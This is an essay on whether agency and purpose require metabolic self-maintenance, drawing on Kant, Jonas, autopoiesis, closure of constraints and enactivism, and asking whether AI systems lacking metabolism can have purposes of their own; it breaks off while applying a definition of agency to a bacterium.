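# Metabolism as the basis of agency, and whether AI systems without it can have purposes of their own

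## What it means to ground agency in self-maintenance

Several schools in the philosophy of biology and cognitive science hold that a system has goals of its own only if it keeps itself in existence by its own activity, as a living cell does. If they are right, an AI system could plan very well and still have no purposes except those that people gave it. The idea is easiest to understand by comparing a thermostat and a bacterium, both of which correct errors.

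A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a set value and switches the heating on when the room is too cold. A swimming bacterium does something similar with sugar, a behavior called chemotaxis. It senses whether the concentration around it is rising or falling and adjusts its swimming so that it tends to end up where there is more. Both systems sense, compare and correct, but failure affects them differently. If the heating never comes on, the thermostat stays intact. A person chose its set value, and the people in the room are the ones who get cold. If the bacterium keeps failing to reach food, it runs out of the matter and energy it needs to rebuild itself, and it falls apart.

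*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) starts from a description that few people would dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in some environment. A system's purpose is intrinsic if the system has it because of what it is, whatever any designer or observer wants. A purpose is derivative if the system has it only because another agent built, trained or interprets the system that way. A thermostat appears to fit the description of an agent, but its purpose is derivative because the set temperature is someone else's goal. The schools discussed here hold that a bacterium's purpose is intrinsic because of the way the bacterium keeps itself in existence.

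Metabolism is the network of chemical reactions by which an organism takes in matter and energy and rebuilds its own parts. A cell's proteins and membrane wear out, and the cell replaces them with the help of other proteins that the same network made earlier. A network of processes that makes the components and boundary it needs to keep going is called autopoietic, from the Greek for self-production. A car factory is not autopoietic because it makes cars rather than its own parts.

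A system of this kind is also precarious, which means that its processes would stop if its own organization ceased to sustain them. A wine glass is fragile but not precarious, because it does not have to do anything to remain a glass. A device can also depend on its own performance to survive without being precarious in this sense. If an engineer fitted the thermostat with a circuit board that cracks at freezing point, it would have to keep the room warm to survive a winter night. But it would still make none of its own parts, and it would last through a mild summer switched off. The schools disagree about how much more than this a system needs before it has a goal of its own.

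### From Kant to autopoiesis

The idea of grounding purpose in self-maintenance is older than the chemistry of metabolism. In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant starts with human craft, where the source of a purpose is easy to identify. When someone builds a house to earn rent, the thought of the future income is one of the causes of the house. A tree has no thoughts, yet its parts seem to be there for something. Kant's answer was that an organism is a "natural purpose", a thing that is both cause and effect of itself. A tree produces other trees of its kind. It grows by turning foreign matter into material that nothing outside the tree could supply. Its parts also maintain one another, since the tree produces the leaves but will die if they are stripped off repeatedly.

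Kant contrasted a tree with a watch. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains, both have parts that make sense only in relation to the whole, but only the tree's parts also produce and maintain each other. Each wheel in a watch is there for the sake of the others, but no wheel produces another, and a watch that has lost a part does not grow a new one. The comparison shows that looking designed is not the test, and Kant did not count usefulness to somebody else either. Snow lets people in Lapland travel by sleigh, but he thought it rash to conclude that snow exists for that purpose.

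Kant did not claim, though, that trees really have purposes. He considered the concept of a natural purpose "regulative", meaning that human beings must use it to investigate organisms but that it leaves open what organisms are in themselves. He called it absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain even a blade of grass by laws that no intention had ordered. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) calls this an unstable middle position. On his account, biologists need the concept of purpose but cannot establish that any purposes exist.

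The philosopher Hans Jonas asserted, as Kant had not, that organisms have purposes of their own. As early as 1944, in the *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas*, he wrote of living form as something that "has itself for a goal". He based this claim on the turnover of matter. A stone stays the same stone by keeping its matter, whereas an organism stays the same organism by constantly replacing its matter. The organism's identity therefore cannot lie in the matter it contains at any moment, and if it ever did coincide with a fixed stock of matter, it would be dead. Jonas concluded that because inertia alone does not keep an organism in existence, it has to do something to continue, and it can fail to do it. Of metabolism he wrote, in a passage that Barandiaran and colleagues quote, that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal."

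Jonas held that a bacterium has a stake in its own continuation and is not simply a chemical process that either goes on or stops. His reason was that human beings are organisms themselves and know striving from the inside; "life can only be known by life." This is probably the weakest part of the tradition. Inside knowledge may be good evidence that humans have purposes, but it is much weaker evidence about bacteria, which people know only from the outside, and it gives no direct evidence that things without a metabolism lack purposes. Weber and Varela, who follow Jonas here, grant that one can describe the circle of metabolism and membrane entirely from the outside, as most biochemists do, but they insist that a point of view is present as well. The outside description leaves out no molecule, though, so further study of the chemistry will not reveal a point of view to someone who doubts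 there is one.

What Jonas lacked was a scientific theory of self-production. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, working in Santiago, Chile, in the early 1970s, supplied one and coined the word autopoiesis for it. In the version that Weber and Varela give, an autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce and destroy components, and the components must do two things:

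- continuously regenerate the network that produces them;
- make the system a distinguishable unit in the space where they exist.

A cell's metabolism produces its membrane, and the membrane makes the metabolism possible by holding the reacting molecules together. An investigator can check both conditions without asking what the cell is for, because the definition doesn't mention purpose.

Weber and Varela argue that a system that produces itself has a basic purpose, which is to maintain its own identity, and that a second purpose follows from this, which is to make sense of its surroundings. They use sucrose as an example. Sucrose can form gradients and cross a cell membrane whether or not anything is alive, but it is food only where a bacterium swims up the gradient and its metabolism uses the molecule to keep going. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami make much the same point in *Making Meaning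 Matter with Irruption Theory* about glucose, which attracts bacteria although being an attractant is not one of its chemical properties. The example is a good one because we can accept it without knowing anything about the bacterium's experience. "Food" is a relation between a molecule and something that needs it. It remains an open question whether needing something already amounts to having a purpose.

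Weber and Varela also concede that a many-celled animal is not just a larger autopoietic unit, because it is not organized by the same self-constructing principles as a cell. They say it inherits its autonomy through its nervous system. So even within this tradition, extending the account from cells to dogs and people requires a separate argument.

### Three meanings of "bottom rung"

That step is usually pictured as a ladder. Reflexes and other fixed responses are near the bottom, and foresight, which means choosing a present action by representing possible futures, is at the top. Ezequiel Di Paolo's review of Jonas's 1966 book, *The Phenomenon of Life*, sets out Jonas's version, which begins with metabolism. Movement comes next and opens a gap between a need and its satisfaction. Perception and action bridge the gap in space, and desire and fear arise because crossing it also takes time.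 Sight then presents a distant object as a whole, detached from the animal that sees it. Finally, human beings make images, which let an absent object guide what they do now, and they apply this skill to themselves, treating their own lives as something to shape. Barandiaran and Moreno, philosophers at the University of the Basque Country, also begin with metabolism, followed by a partly independent subsystem that regulates it, then movement, and then a nervous system once behaviour becomes complex enough to require one.

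The statement that metabolism is the bottom rung can mean quite different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The claim that agency is grounded in self-maintenance may be a historical one, that foresight evolved in creatures that metabolize. Nobody disputes this, but very little follows from it for AI, just as the fact that flight evolved in animals with muscles doesn't mean that aeroplanes need them.

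It may instead be a claim about what foresight needs to operate. In Jonas's account, an animal can move only because its metabolism stores energy for the movement, and the same goes for a brain that plans. This claim is also true, and a version of it holds for machines, since a data centre needs electricity and people to replace failed parts. But a system can get this support from outside itself. A patient on a ventilator depends on a machine and a hospital for every breath, and nobody infers that the patient's purposes belong to the hospital.

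The constitutive claim is far stronger. It holds that nothing is a purpose unless it serves a self-maintaining system. A planner that maintains nothing would then have no purposes of its own, however far ahead it planned. Only this claim counts against the idea that AI systems could have purposes of their own. Evidence that human thought evolved from metabolism and runs on it supports the other two claims, but not this one.

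Di Paolo notes that Jonas does not always keep the readings apart, and questions his account of forms of life more complex than bare metabolism. Jonas argues that metabolism sets its own standard, because it either rebuilds itself or ends. For the later forms of life, he has only an intuition that each brings values of its own, which leaves open whether sex and the care of offspring ultimately derive from metabolism. A Pacific salmon that swims upriver, spawns and dies is hardly preserving itself. This is a problem for the view that every purpose must promote the survival of the creature that has it, but it is compatible with a weaker version of the constitutive claim, which allows a creature any goal, even its own death, as long as the creature is a self-maintaining system. The weaker version is much easier to defend, and it equally rules out purposes in a machine that maintains nothing.

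### The argument against purposes in AI

With the constitutive claim in place, the argument about AI is short:

1. A system has a purpose of its own only if outcomes matter to it.
2. Outcomes matter only to a system that must sustain itself.
3. Present AI systems do not sustain themselves.
4. So their foresight is derivative: whatever purposes it serves come from the people who build, train, use or interpret them.

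The conclusion follows from the premises if any purpose that is not a system's own must come from another agent. It concerns only where a system's purposes come from and implies nothing about how well the system pursues them. A machine with only derivative purposes could still plan better than any human and do great damage in the process.

Philosophically, the argument depends almost entirely on step 2. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that an agent can fail by some norm, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. The difficulty is to explain where the norm comes from. A thermostat's norm comes from its owner, while a bacterium's comes from the conditions it needs to continue existing. The same paper makes a parallel argument about what makes something a distinct individual. If a system counts as one thing only because an observer treats it as one, then something must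 make the observer one thing too, and if that is another observer, the explanation never ends. So some systems must distinguish themselves from their surroundings without help, and living things do.

That is a reasonable argument that self-defining systems exist, and a similar one would show that not every purpose can be borrowed. But step 2 requires self-maintenance to be the only source of purposes that aren't borrowed, and the argument shows only that there must be some source.

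Step 3 is a different kind of claim because it describes machines as engineers now build them, with hardware that people manufacture, power and repair. Engineers could in principle make the claim false by building machines that maintain themselves.

The schools disagree about different steps. Defenders of the biological autonomy view accept all four and take "sustain itself" to mean metabolism. They analyse metabolism as a closure of constraints, a mutual dependence among the structures that channel a cell's energy. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* credits this approach with making biological purpose a natural fact, where Kant had found a conflict between purpose and mechanism. Enactivists, or at least the group that *Living Systems* identifies as giving autopoiesis a central place, accept steps 1 and 2. But Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde do not restrict agency to living organisms, so for them step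 3 needs checking against their three conditions for agency, not just against the absence of a metabolism. Michael Levin, a biologist who studies goal pursuit in cells and tissues without brains, denies step 2, since he places goals before life and compares agents by the size of the largest goals they can pursue. Those who explain purpose by feedback deny step 1, because they think having a goal is just steadily correcting error toward some state. Those who explain it by selection deny step 2, and hold that a history of selection can determine what a thing is for whether or not it sustains itself. Those who explain it by interpretation reject the contrast on which step 1 depends, because they think even humans have purposes only in the sense that attributing purposes to them is a good way to predict what they will do.

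## Agency as a product of metabolism: the biological autonomy view

Defenders of the biological autonomy view accept every step of the argument against purposes in AI, so they need to explain how maintaining itself could give a system a goal that nobody assigned. Alvaro Moreno and Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo, at the University of the Basque Country, were working on an explanation by 2000, and Matteo Mossio has since helped develop it into its present form.

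Proponents of the biological autonomy view build on the theory of autopoiesis but find it too vague. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, object that the theory describes a cell as circular without specifying the kind of circularity. Circles of causes are common. Water evaporates from the sea, falls as rain and returns to the sea through rivers, but nobody thinks the water cycle has a goal. Circularity can therefore explain why a bacterium has purposes only if the bacterium is circular in a different way.

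### Constraints and closure

Montévil and Mossio look for the difference by separating the materials that change in a cell from the structures that steer the change. They call such a structure a constraint: it channels a process and comes through it unchanged. More exactly, suppose that a process turns A into B over a time τ. A structure C is a constraint on that process if it meets two conditions:

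- the process runs differently under the influence of C than it would without it;
- the features of C that make the difference stay the same over the time τ.

Without blood vessels, oxygen would spread through the body only by diffusion. Vessels carry it close to every cell, and they have the same shape when the oxygen arrives as when it left the lungs. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, changes briefly while bound to the reacting molecule and then recovers its original form. The reacting molecule is not a constraint, because the reaction uses it up.

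Whether an enzyme counts as a constraint depends on the time τ. It outlasts the reaction it speeds up, but over longer periods it decays and the cell has to replace it. The same enzyme is therefore a constraint on one time scale and a product on another, which allows constraints to depend on each other.

A constraint also supplies no energy to the process. Montévil and Mossio argue that this is true even of the heart, which seems to push the blood. The push comes from chemical energy in the heart's muscle cells, which each beat uses up. The constraint is the heart's architecture, the arrangement of its fibres and electrical wiring, which directs that energy into the blood and which each beat leaves largely unchanged. Constraints of this kind rarely make anything happen that would be strictly impossible without them. A reaction that an enzyme speeds up could in principle happen without it,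 but it might take centuries, which is too slow for a cell.

Constraints depend on one another when one steers the process that makes or repairs another. Ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, build an enzyme by following the sequence of a messenger RNA molecule. The building uses up neither the ribosomes nor the messenger RNA, so both are constraints on it, and the enzyme depends on both. A set of constraints has closure when three things are true of it:

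- each constraint depends directly on at least one other constraint in the set;
- each constraint helps to produce or maintain at least one other;
- the set cannot be split into two sets that are each closed.

The word "directly" excludes looser partnerships. If some members of a group hunt and others cook, they all depend on one another, but the hunters' work feeds the group only after further steps such as cooking. Montévil and Mossio therefore don't count the group as a single closed system.

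The water cycle fails for a simpler reason. Clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another, but none of them controls how another is produced while staying unchanged itself. Things such as the ground and the sun do that, and the cycle does not maintain them. An inclined plane also fails, because it constrains a ball that rolls down it but the rolling does not help produce the plane.

In the case where closure takes the form of a ring of *n* constraints, each constraint steers the production of the next. Constraint *i* acts over a time τᵢ and takes a time τᵢ₋₁ to make, which is the time over which the previous constraint acts. The differences τᵢ − τᵢ₋₁ add up to zero around the ring, so unless all the times are equal, the system needs some parts to take longer to make than to do their job, and others to take less. Alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that helps bone to mineralize, is quick to make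 and slow in its effect. A snapshot of an organism therefore can't show closure, and an observer has to follow the organism for long enough to see both the slow dependences and the fast ones.

A system with closure still depends on its surroundings. A cell takes in food, gives off heat, and relies on many outside conditions that it does nothing to maintain. Its constraints depend on one another in a closed circle, but matter and energy continue to flow through it.

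### How a cell pays for its own machinery

A much simplified cell shows how this works. It has a membrane, enzymes, ribosomes, messenger RNA and ion pumps, which are proteins in the membrane that move charged atoms across it. The enzymes help make the ribosomes and messenger RNA.

| Constraint | What it steers | What maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Keeps the reacting molecules together and slows the leakage of ions | Enzymes steer the making of its fatty molecules; pumps help to stop the cell from swelling and bursting |
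| Enzymes | Speed up the reactions that break down food and build parts | Ribosomes and messenger RNA steer their assembly; pumps and membrane keep concentrations in the range where they work |
| Ion pumps | Use stored energy to move ions against the direction in which they would drift | Ribosomes and messenger RNA steer their assembly; the membrane holds them in place |

If a poison stops a cell's ion pumps, ions leak back across the membrane until the concentrations inside no longer suit the enzymes. In an animal cell, water follows the ions in and the cell swells. The reactions that capture energy from food slow down, so the cell has less energy to make new enzymes and repair the membrane, while the existing enzymes keep decaying at their usual rate. By contrast, Montévil and Mossio point out that a computer's components do not disintegrate when someone takes the computer apart.

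The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman explained the energy side of this circle using the chemist Peter Atkins's description of work as a constrained release of energy. Petrol burning in an open dish only warms the air, but in an engine it drives a piston, because the cylinder leaves the hot gas one direction in which to expand. The cylinder is a constraint, and people had to make it before the engine could do any work. In a cell, constraints also turn released energy into work, but some of that work builds the constraints themselves. Kauffman calls this a work-constraint cycle.

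Suppose a cell captures 100 units of energy from its food and uses 30 of them to replace worn enzymes and patch its membrane. If it skipped these repairs, it would have more energy for other things today, but its enzymes would keep decaying. Tomorrow it might capture only 80 units, then 50, and eventually too little to repair anything. An engine, by contrast, can put all its output into work for its owner because someone else maintains it.

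### From closure to function and norm

*An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) connects closure to purpose by using it to explain what it means for a part to be *for* something. On this account, a part has a function if it helps maintain the organization of the whole system, that organization in turn produces and maintains the part, and the system has different parts that contribute in different ways.

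The heart meets all of these conditions. It pumps blood, which keeps the body alive, and the body keeps the heart alive. So "because it pumps blood" is an acceptable answer to why the heart is there, and it doesn't require the future to cause the past. Monday's pumping is part of the reason there is still a heart on Tuesday. This explains most of the mystery in Kant's idea of something that is "cause and effect of itself".

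The definition sorts cases fairly well. Oxygen helps to maintain an animal, but the animal does not produce it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful but say it has no function. A tumour perpetuates itself, but it has no function on this account either, because a part has a function only if it helps the whole system to continue, and a tumour does the opposite. Eyes are a harder case, since blind people survive. Mossio and colleagues answer that a body can maintain itself in more than one way. A sighted person's way of life depends on vision, and someone who loses it has to find other ways of getting food and moving around, so eyes have a function even though people can live without them.

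Noses are a difficult case for the view that a part's function is its contribution to self-maintenance. A nose warms and moistens air, but it also holds up glasses, which help some people look after themselves. Mossio and colleagues accept that supporting glasses may be a secondary function of the nose. They reserve the term "primary function" for the contribution a part makes in the most basic form of self-maintenance, and concede that what counts as most basic depends on the context. A theory that ties functions to past natural selection would rule out supporting glasses as a function, but it would also make a heart's function depend on its ancestry rather than on what it does now.

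The same circular dependence also supplies the norm that a part ought to do whatever its own continued production depends on. A heart that pumps too weakly is a bad heart, not merely an unusual one, because the body still produces it but it no longer makes its contribution properly. Saborido and Moreno extend the idea to medicine. They treat health as a value with a biological basis, so calling an organ diseased describes the state of an organism and does not only express someone's preference.

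Mossio and colleagues reason that a self-maintaining system "must" behave in certain ways because otherwise it would cease to exist. But an ice cube must also stay below freezing to continue existing, and nobody thinks a melting ice cube has done something wrong. The defender can answer that a cell's own activity helps cause the conditions it needs, whereas an ice cube does nothing to stay frozen. That difference is real, but it is a causal one, and someone could accept the whole account of constraints and still doubt that continuing to exist is *good* for a bacterium.

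I think the account explains where a standard comes from but leaves open why anyone should call it a value.

 That is still worth having. No observer gets to decide which concentrations of ions a cell can survive.

In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda proposes two tests for any attempt to make agency scientifically respectable, causal location and explanatory indispensability. The autonomy view seems to do well on the first, since it identifies a particular causal structure and explains how to look for it. Indispensability is harder to show, because a chemist could describe each reaction in the cell without mentioning functions. The defender's best reply is that such a description would list the reactions without explaining why they keep occurring together.

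### From the ion pump to the nervous system

Unlike the functions discussed so far, which belong to parts, agency belongs to the whole system. On the autonomy view, it is the aspect of closure that involves the system's surroundings. A system acts when its own organization drives an exchange with its surroundings and the exchange helps to maintain that organization. Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno built this into their definition of basic autonomy in 2000. *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* restates the definition, describing an autonomous system as one that generates both internal and interactive constraints to modulate the flow of matter and energy it needs.

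The ion pump is about the smallest example of agency produced by metabolism. Ions that drift into the cell through a membrane channel follow their gradient. A pump pushes them back out against it, using energy the cell captured and a protein the cell built, and this keeps concentrations at levels that let the cell go on building. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno use the same loop as a basic case of mutual dependence, in which active transport maintains the concentrations that metabolic reactions need, and those reactions produce the membrane that the ions are transported across.

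Calling ion pumping an action doesn't imply that the cell wants or decides anything. Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) hold that in the simplest autonomous systems, building oneself and acting on the environment are two aspects of one organization, which only the theorist separates. Pumping ions, for example, is metabolism viewed at the membrane.

Regulation adds flexibility to a closed network, which could otherwise absorb small disturbances only in the ways its chemistry allows. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, for example, a repressor protein blocks the gene for a lactose-digesting enzyme. When lactose is present, a molecule derived from it makes the repressor release the gene. The repressor controls whether the cell makes the enzyme, which is another constraint, but takes no part in digestion itself. It therefore lets the cell switch from one way of maintaining itself to another. Regulation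 of this kind is the partly independent subsystem that Barandiaran and Moreno place just above bare metabolism. Members of the school disagree about whether a primitive cell that pumped ions at a fixed rate would already be an agent, or whether agency begins only when a system can adjust what it does to its circumstances.

Pumps let a cell control what crosses its membrane, and swimming lets it move to new surroundings. In *E. coli* the two are closely connected, since the motors that turn its swimming filaments run on protons flowing back into the cell after the cell has pumped them out. A bacterium that swims towards sugar uses energy before it gets the food, but using the energy and taking in the food are still parts of one metabolism.

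That changes as bodies grow. Moreno and Etxeberria link the separation of behaviour from self-construction to an increase in size, and the physics of diffusion suggests why size should matter. The time a molecule takes to diffuse across a distance *x* is roughly *x*²/2*D*, where *D* measures how fast it spreads. For a small molecule in water, *D* is about 10⁻⁹ square metres per second, so it crosses a micrometre, about the width of a bacterium, in half a millisecond. To cross a centimetre it needs about fourteen hours. An animal that relied on diffusion to signal its muscles would react far too slowly to escape a predator.

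Nerve cells solve the problem with fast electrical signals. The pattern of these signals can also vary a great deal without upsetting the body's chemistry, because nerve impulses deliver no food and repair no tissue. This leaves the nervous system free to coordinate distant muscles and to change with experience. It still depends on metabolism, because nerve cells can fire only if ion pumps maintain the difference in charge across their membranes.

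On the autonomy view, purpose begins with the first closed network, and regulation, movement and nerves only give organisms better ways to pursue it. Nervous systems are harder to fit into this account, because the freedom that makes them useful also means that metabolism no longer determines what an animal pursues from moment to moment. Play, curiosity and risky displays are easier to explain as activities that metabolism makes possible than as activities whose goal is to maintain metabolism.

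### Flames and hurricanes

A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat melts and vaporizes more wax and keeps the temperature high enough for the vapour to burn, while the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. A hurricane likewise helps to maintain the flow of energy that sustains it. If self-maintenance is enough for something to have purposes, then candle flames and hurricanes have them too.

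In 2009, Mossio and colleagues granted that flames and hurricanes have closure but denied that their components have functions. A flame may contain many kinds of molecule, but they all combine to produce a single pattern, and the flame makes no separate parts that do separate jobs, whereas a cell makes a membrane and enzymes that do different jobs. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) later reserved the term "closure" for sets of several mutually dependent constraints, in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*. A flame no longer qualifies because it has only one constraint, the flame itself.

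There is a decent argument that this is more than a redefinition to exclude an embarrassing case. If a single structure does everything, nothing can malfunction, because the structure either persists or is gone. If many structures depend on one another, one can fail while the others keep the system alive, and the system may compensate. Only a system of this second kind can work badly and still exist.

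A hurricane is a harder case for this reply than a flame. It has an eye, a surrounding wall of cloud and long bands of rain, and these look rather like parts. The defender has to say that they are features of one circulation, and that none of them directs the production of another as a ribosome directs the production of an enzyme. That may well be right, but somebody would have to show it using the physics of storms.

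The larger problem is that both papers exclude less than they seem to. Each denies that a flame's components have functions, yet each also treats the conditions of the flame's existence as norms for its activity. The argument about AI depends on whether a system has norms of its own, and by this standard a candle flame does. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, acknowledge that such simple self-organizing systems remain controversial. The best reply is probably to accept that the flame has a norm but deny that it is an agent, because nothing in it detects that the wax is running low or responds. But that reply uses regulation to explain much of what the theory used closure to explain.

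This account leaves open whether only living things can qualify. The definition of closure does not mention carbon, or even chemistry, and Montévil and Mossio state that a system with closure need not be an organism. Mossio and Bich allow that ecosystems might have closure, but consider it "highly unlikely" outside biology. That is an empirical judgement, and a machine that rebuilt its own constraints would count against it. In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, Moreno takes the possibility of artificial agents seriously, but argues that building one will first require studying how living things came to be agents.

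### Reproduction

In 2006, the philosopher Craig Delancey objected that semen clearly has a function, yet it does nothing to keep alive the animal that produces it. The offspring owes its existence to the semen but did not make it, so neither father nor offspring both makes the semen and depends on it to exist. Delancey's solution was to accept two kinds of function, one for parts that sustain an individual and another for parts that reproduce it.

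The autonomy theorists wanted a single definition. In 2009 Mossio and colleagues suggested that reproductive organs might serve some larger self-maintaining system to which individual organisms belong. Other writers had proposed the species as that system, but Delancey had already objected that a species has no clear boundary or stable form, which makes it hard to see as the same kind of system as an organism.

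By 2011 Saborido and colleagues had a better answer. They argued that a woman of fifty is the same organization as the girl of five she once was, even though her size, shape and most of her matter have changed, because each stage of her life passed its organization on to the next through an unbroken material connection. Parents pass on their organization in the same way, since an egg is a living piece of the mother before it is part of the child. Parent and child together therefore form one self-maintaining organization that lasts longer than either of them, and semen helps to maintain it.

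They add a point about chemistry that makes the reply less contrived. A self-producing network falls apart if it replaces its components more slowly than they decay, and it grows and eventually divides if it replaces them faster. It could maintain itself without reproducing only if the two rates balanced exactly, which is unlikely. The earliest such systems therefore usually persisted by reproducing.

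This solves the problem of semen, but the criterion is hard to limit. Material continuity links a child to its parent and the parent to the grandparent, and if life had a single origin, it links every organism to the first cells. All life on Earth would then be one self-maintaining organization. Saborido and colleagues treat the choice between an individual and a longer line of descent as a matter of "zooming", which depends on what one is trying to explain. But the theory was attractive because it found norms that no observer had chosen.

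A defender can say that closure exists at each level, whichever level the observer chooses to examine. That seems fair when the norms at those levels agree, but they can conflict. Swimming upriver to spawn is bad for the individual salmon, which dies afterward, but good for its lineage. The theory derives a norm from closure at each level, and no further fact about closure determines which norm is the salmon's own.

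## Agency as any self-sustaining organization: the enactive view

The autonomy theorists' best reason for denying that a candle flame is an agent is that the flame does not regulate itself. Enactivists made regulation part of the definition of agency, and then dropped the requirement that an agent be alive. Enactivism is the approach to the mind that Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They held that a creature brings about, through its own activity, a world in which things are significant to it, rather than forming an inner picture of a ready-made world.

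Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argued against Weber and Varela that autopoiesis alone cannot explain this significance, because a network of processes either produces itself or it doesn't. Suppose a cell falls apart when its stored energy drops below 20 units. A well-fed cell has 90 units, while a starving one has 25 and is losing one every minute. Both cells are producing themselves, so they are equally autopoietic. The starving cell will be gone in about five minutes, but then there will be no cell for anything to be bad for. The definition of autopoiesis gives no sense in which the starving cell is worse off while it is still alive, so it can't explain why finding sugar would be good for it.

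Di Paolo's remedy was adaptivity, a system's ability to detect that it is drifting toward the limits of its viability (the range of conditions in which it can go on existing) and to act against the drift. The starving cell would be adaptive if its falling energy made it swim differently and it reached sugar in time. In Di Paolo's description, the response switches on when the system senses a bad trend and switches off once the trend has reversed. Adaptivity comes in degrees, since one cell may respond earlier than another, or to more kinds of danger. It also differs from toughness, because a thick cell wall helps a cell survive but does the same thing whether the cell is thriving or about to burst.

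Enactivists call the result sense-making, meaning that events acquire a value for the system because they affect whether it can continue. Adaptivity alone can't produce this value. A thermostat that measures how fast a room is cooling and turns the heating on early also detects a drift toward a limit and acts against it, but the limit is still its owner's. The enactive account therefore needs self-production, or something like it, as well as adaptivity.

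Barrett, who has written on value in enactive theory, objects that even the two together leave open the main question, which is whether enactivists have found real purposes in nature or only a more sophisticated explanation of why organisms seem to have them. Barrett also asks whether a norm that only rules things out could be enough. This second worry seems right as far as it goes, because adaptivity distinguishes recovering from declining but does not rank two courses of action that are equally safe.

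The link between the enactive view and autopoiesis is now fairly loose. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) consider the label "autopoietic enactivism" potentially misleading because enactivism's main ideas extend the original theory and perhaps depart from it. The 2009 definition of agency shows how far they depart.

### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues wanted a definition of agency that did not assume what it was supposed to explain. A well-known AI textbook by Russell and Norvig defines an agent as anything that someone can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. But "perceiving" and "acting" need as much explanation as "agent", and someone with enough imagination can view almost anything this way. Barandiaran and colleagues instead proposed that an agent must define itself as an individual (individuality), be the source of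 its interactions with its environment (interactional asymmetry), and follow norms of its own (normativity).

The enactive case for individuality begins with examples of things that are not individuals in their own right. A desk, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone works there. Gravity holds the planets together, but what belongs to a planetary system is still partly a matter of convention. A robot's parts are bolted together, but people treat them as one thing because the whole does something useful. In Jonas's terms, an organism owns its identity, while an artifact has its identity on loan from the people who recognize it.

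If every system got its identity from another system, the regress would never end, so some system must define its own identity. But it doesn't follow that every agent must. A person can give a robot its identity, and the regress stops there because the person, being alive, defines their own. A better reason to require this of every agent is that if an observer decides where a system ends and its surroundings begin, the observer also decides whether an action came from the system or its surroundings.

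That is the subject of interactional asymmetry, and Barandiaran and colleagues reject two simple accounts of it. One is that the agent supplies the energy for what happens. A gliding bird counts against this, because the wind does nearly all the work and the bird contributes only slight movements of its wings. The other account treats the agent as the side whose changes statistically precede and predict changes on the other side. But apart from a split second at the start, someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it go through almost the same physical process. Their own proposal takes three equations:

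- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of its environment, Q is all the conditions that shape their interaction, and p is the conditions that the agent can change. The rates of change dS/dt and dE/dt each depend on both S and E. The asymmetry is in the equation for Δp, which contains S but not E. During some interval T, the agent changes the conditions of the interaction, while the environment typically does not.

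A diver at the top of a cliff is interacting with solid rock. A brief sequence of muscle movements changes S, which produces a Δp, the change from contact with the rock to free fall. After that, gravity and air resistance determine almost all of the diver's motion. Someone who slips falls in the same way but did not produce the change. The same muscle movements in a field would result in a small hop, so the effect depends on Q as well as on the diver.

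Barandiaran and colleagues admit that it is often up to the modeller whether something counts as a parameter or a variable. If the modeller includes the angle of the bird's wing among the parameters, p, the bird is modulating its interaction with the air. If the angle is included among the variables, S, the wing and the air are affecting each other, though the bird flies the same way in both models. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, can't be rewritten as variables, and they suggest that a better account would tie asymmetry to norms. Until someone provides that account, the source of an action depends partly on how a scientist writes the equations, which is awkward for a definition meant not to depend on an observer.

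The normativity requirement excludes movements that come from the individual but aren't directed at anything. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of the tremor in their hand but isn't trying to do anything by it. The norm must also be the system's own, though Barandiaran and colleagues allow that individuals can adopt a social norm from other people, provided that they then act on it and that success or failure affects them in some way.

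They apply the three conditions to five cases:

| Case | Does it define itself as an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction follow its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No, the container sets its limits | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No, the flow is ordinary physics | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
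| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother is | Yes, the kitten needs the warmth | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four of the five examples are individuals, but three of those four still don't qualify as agents. Each verdict applies only to a particular interaction, so the person with the tremor is an agent when reaching for a cup.

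### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

The conditions help to sort cases but don't describe what sort of system could meet them. For that, Barandiaran and colleagues give a fuller definition. A system S is an agent, for a particular coupling C with an environment E, if and only if all of these hold:

- S is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would tend to run down in isolation.
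- E consists of the processes outside S that can affect S and that S affects.
- S depends on certain conditions, which S itself specifies and which depend in turn on E.
- S modulates C, which means that it alters the constraints that determine how S and E interact.
- The alteration is adaptive, which means that it helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

A system has an autonomous organization if it meets the requirements about the network, its environment and its needs. It is an agent if it also meets the requirements of modulation and adaptivity.

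An *E. coli* bacterium swims in a fairly straight line while its motors turn one way. When they reverse, it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. If the water has a higher concentration of sugar on one side, the definition applies to the bacterium as follows.

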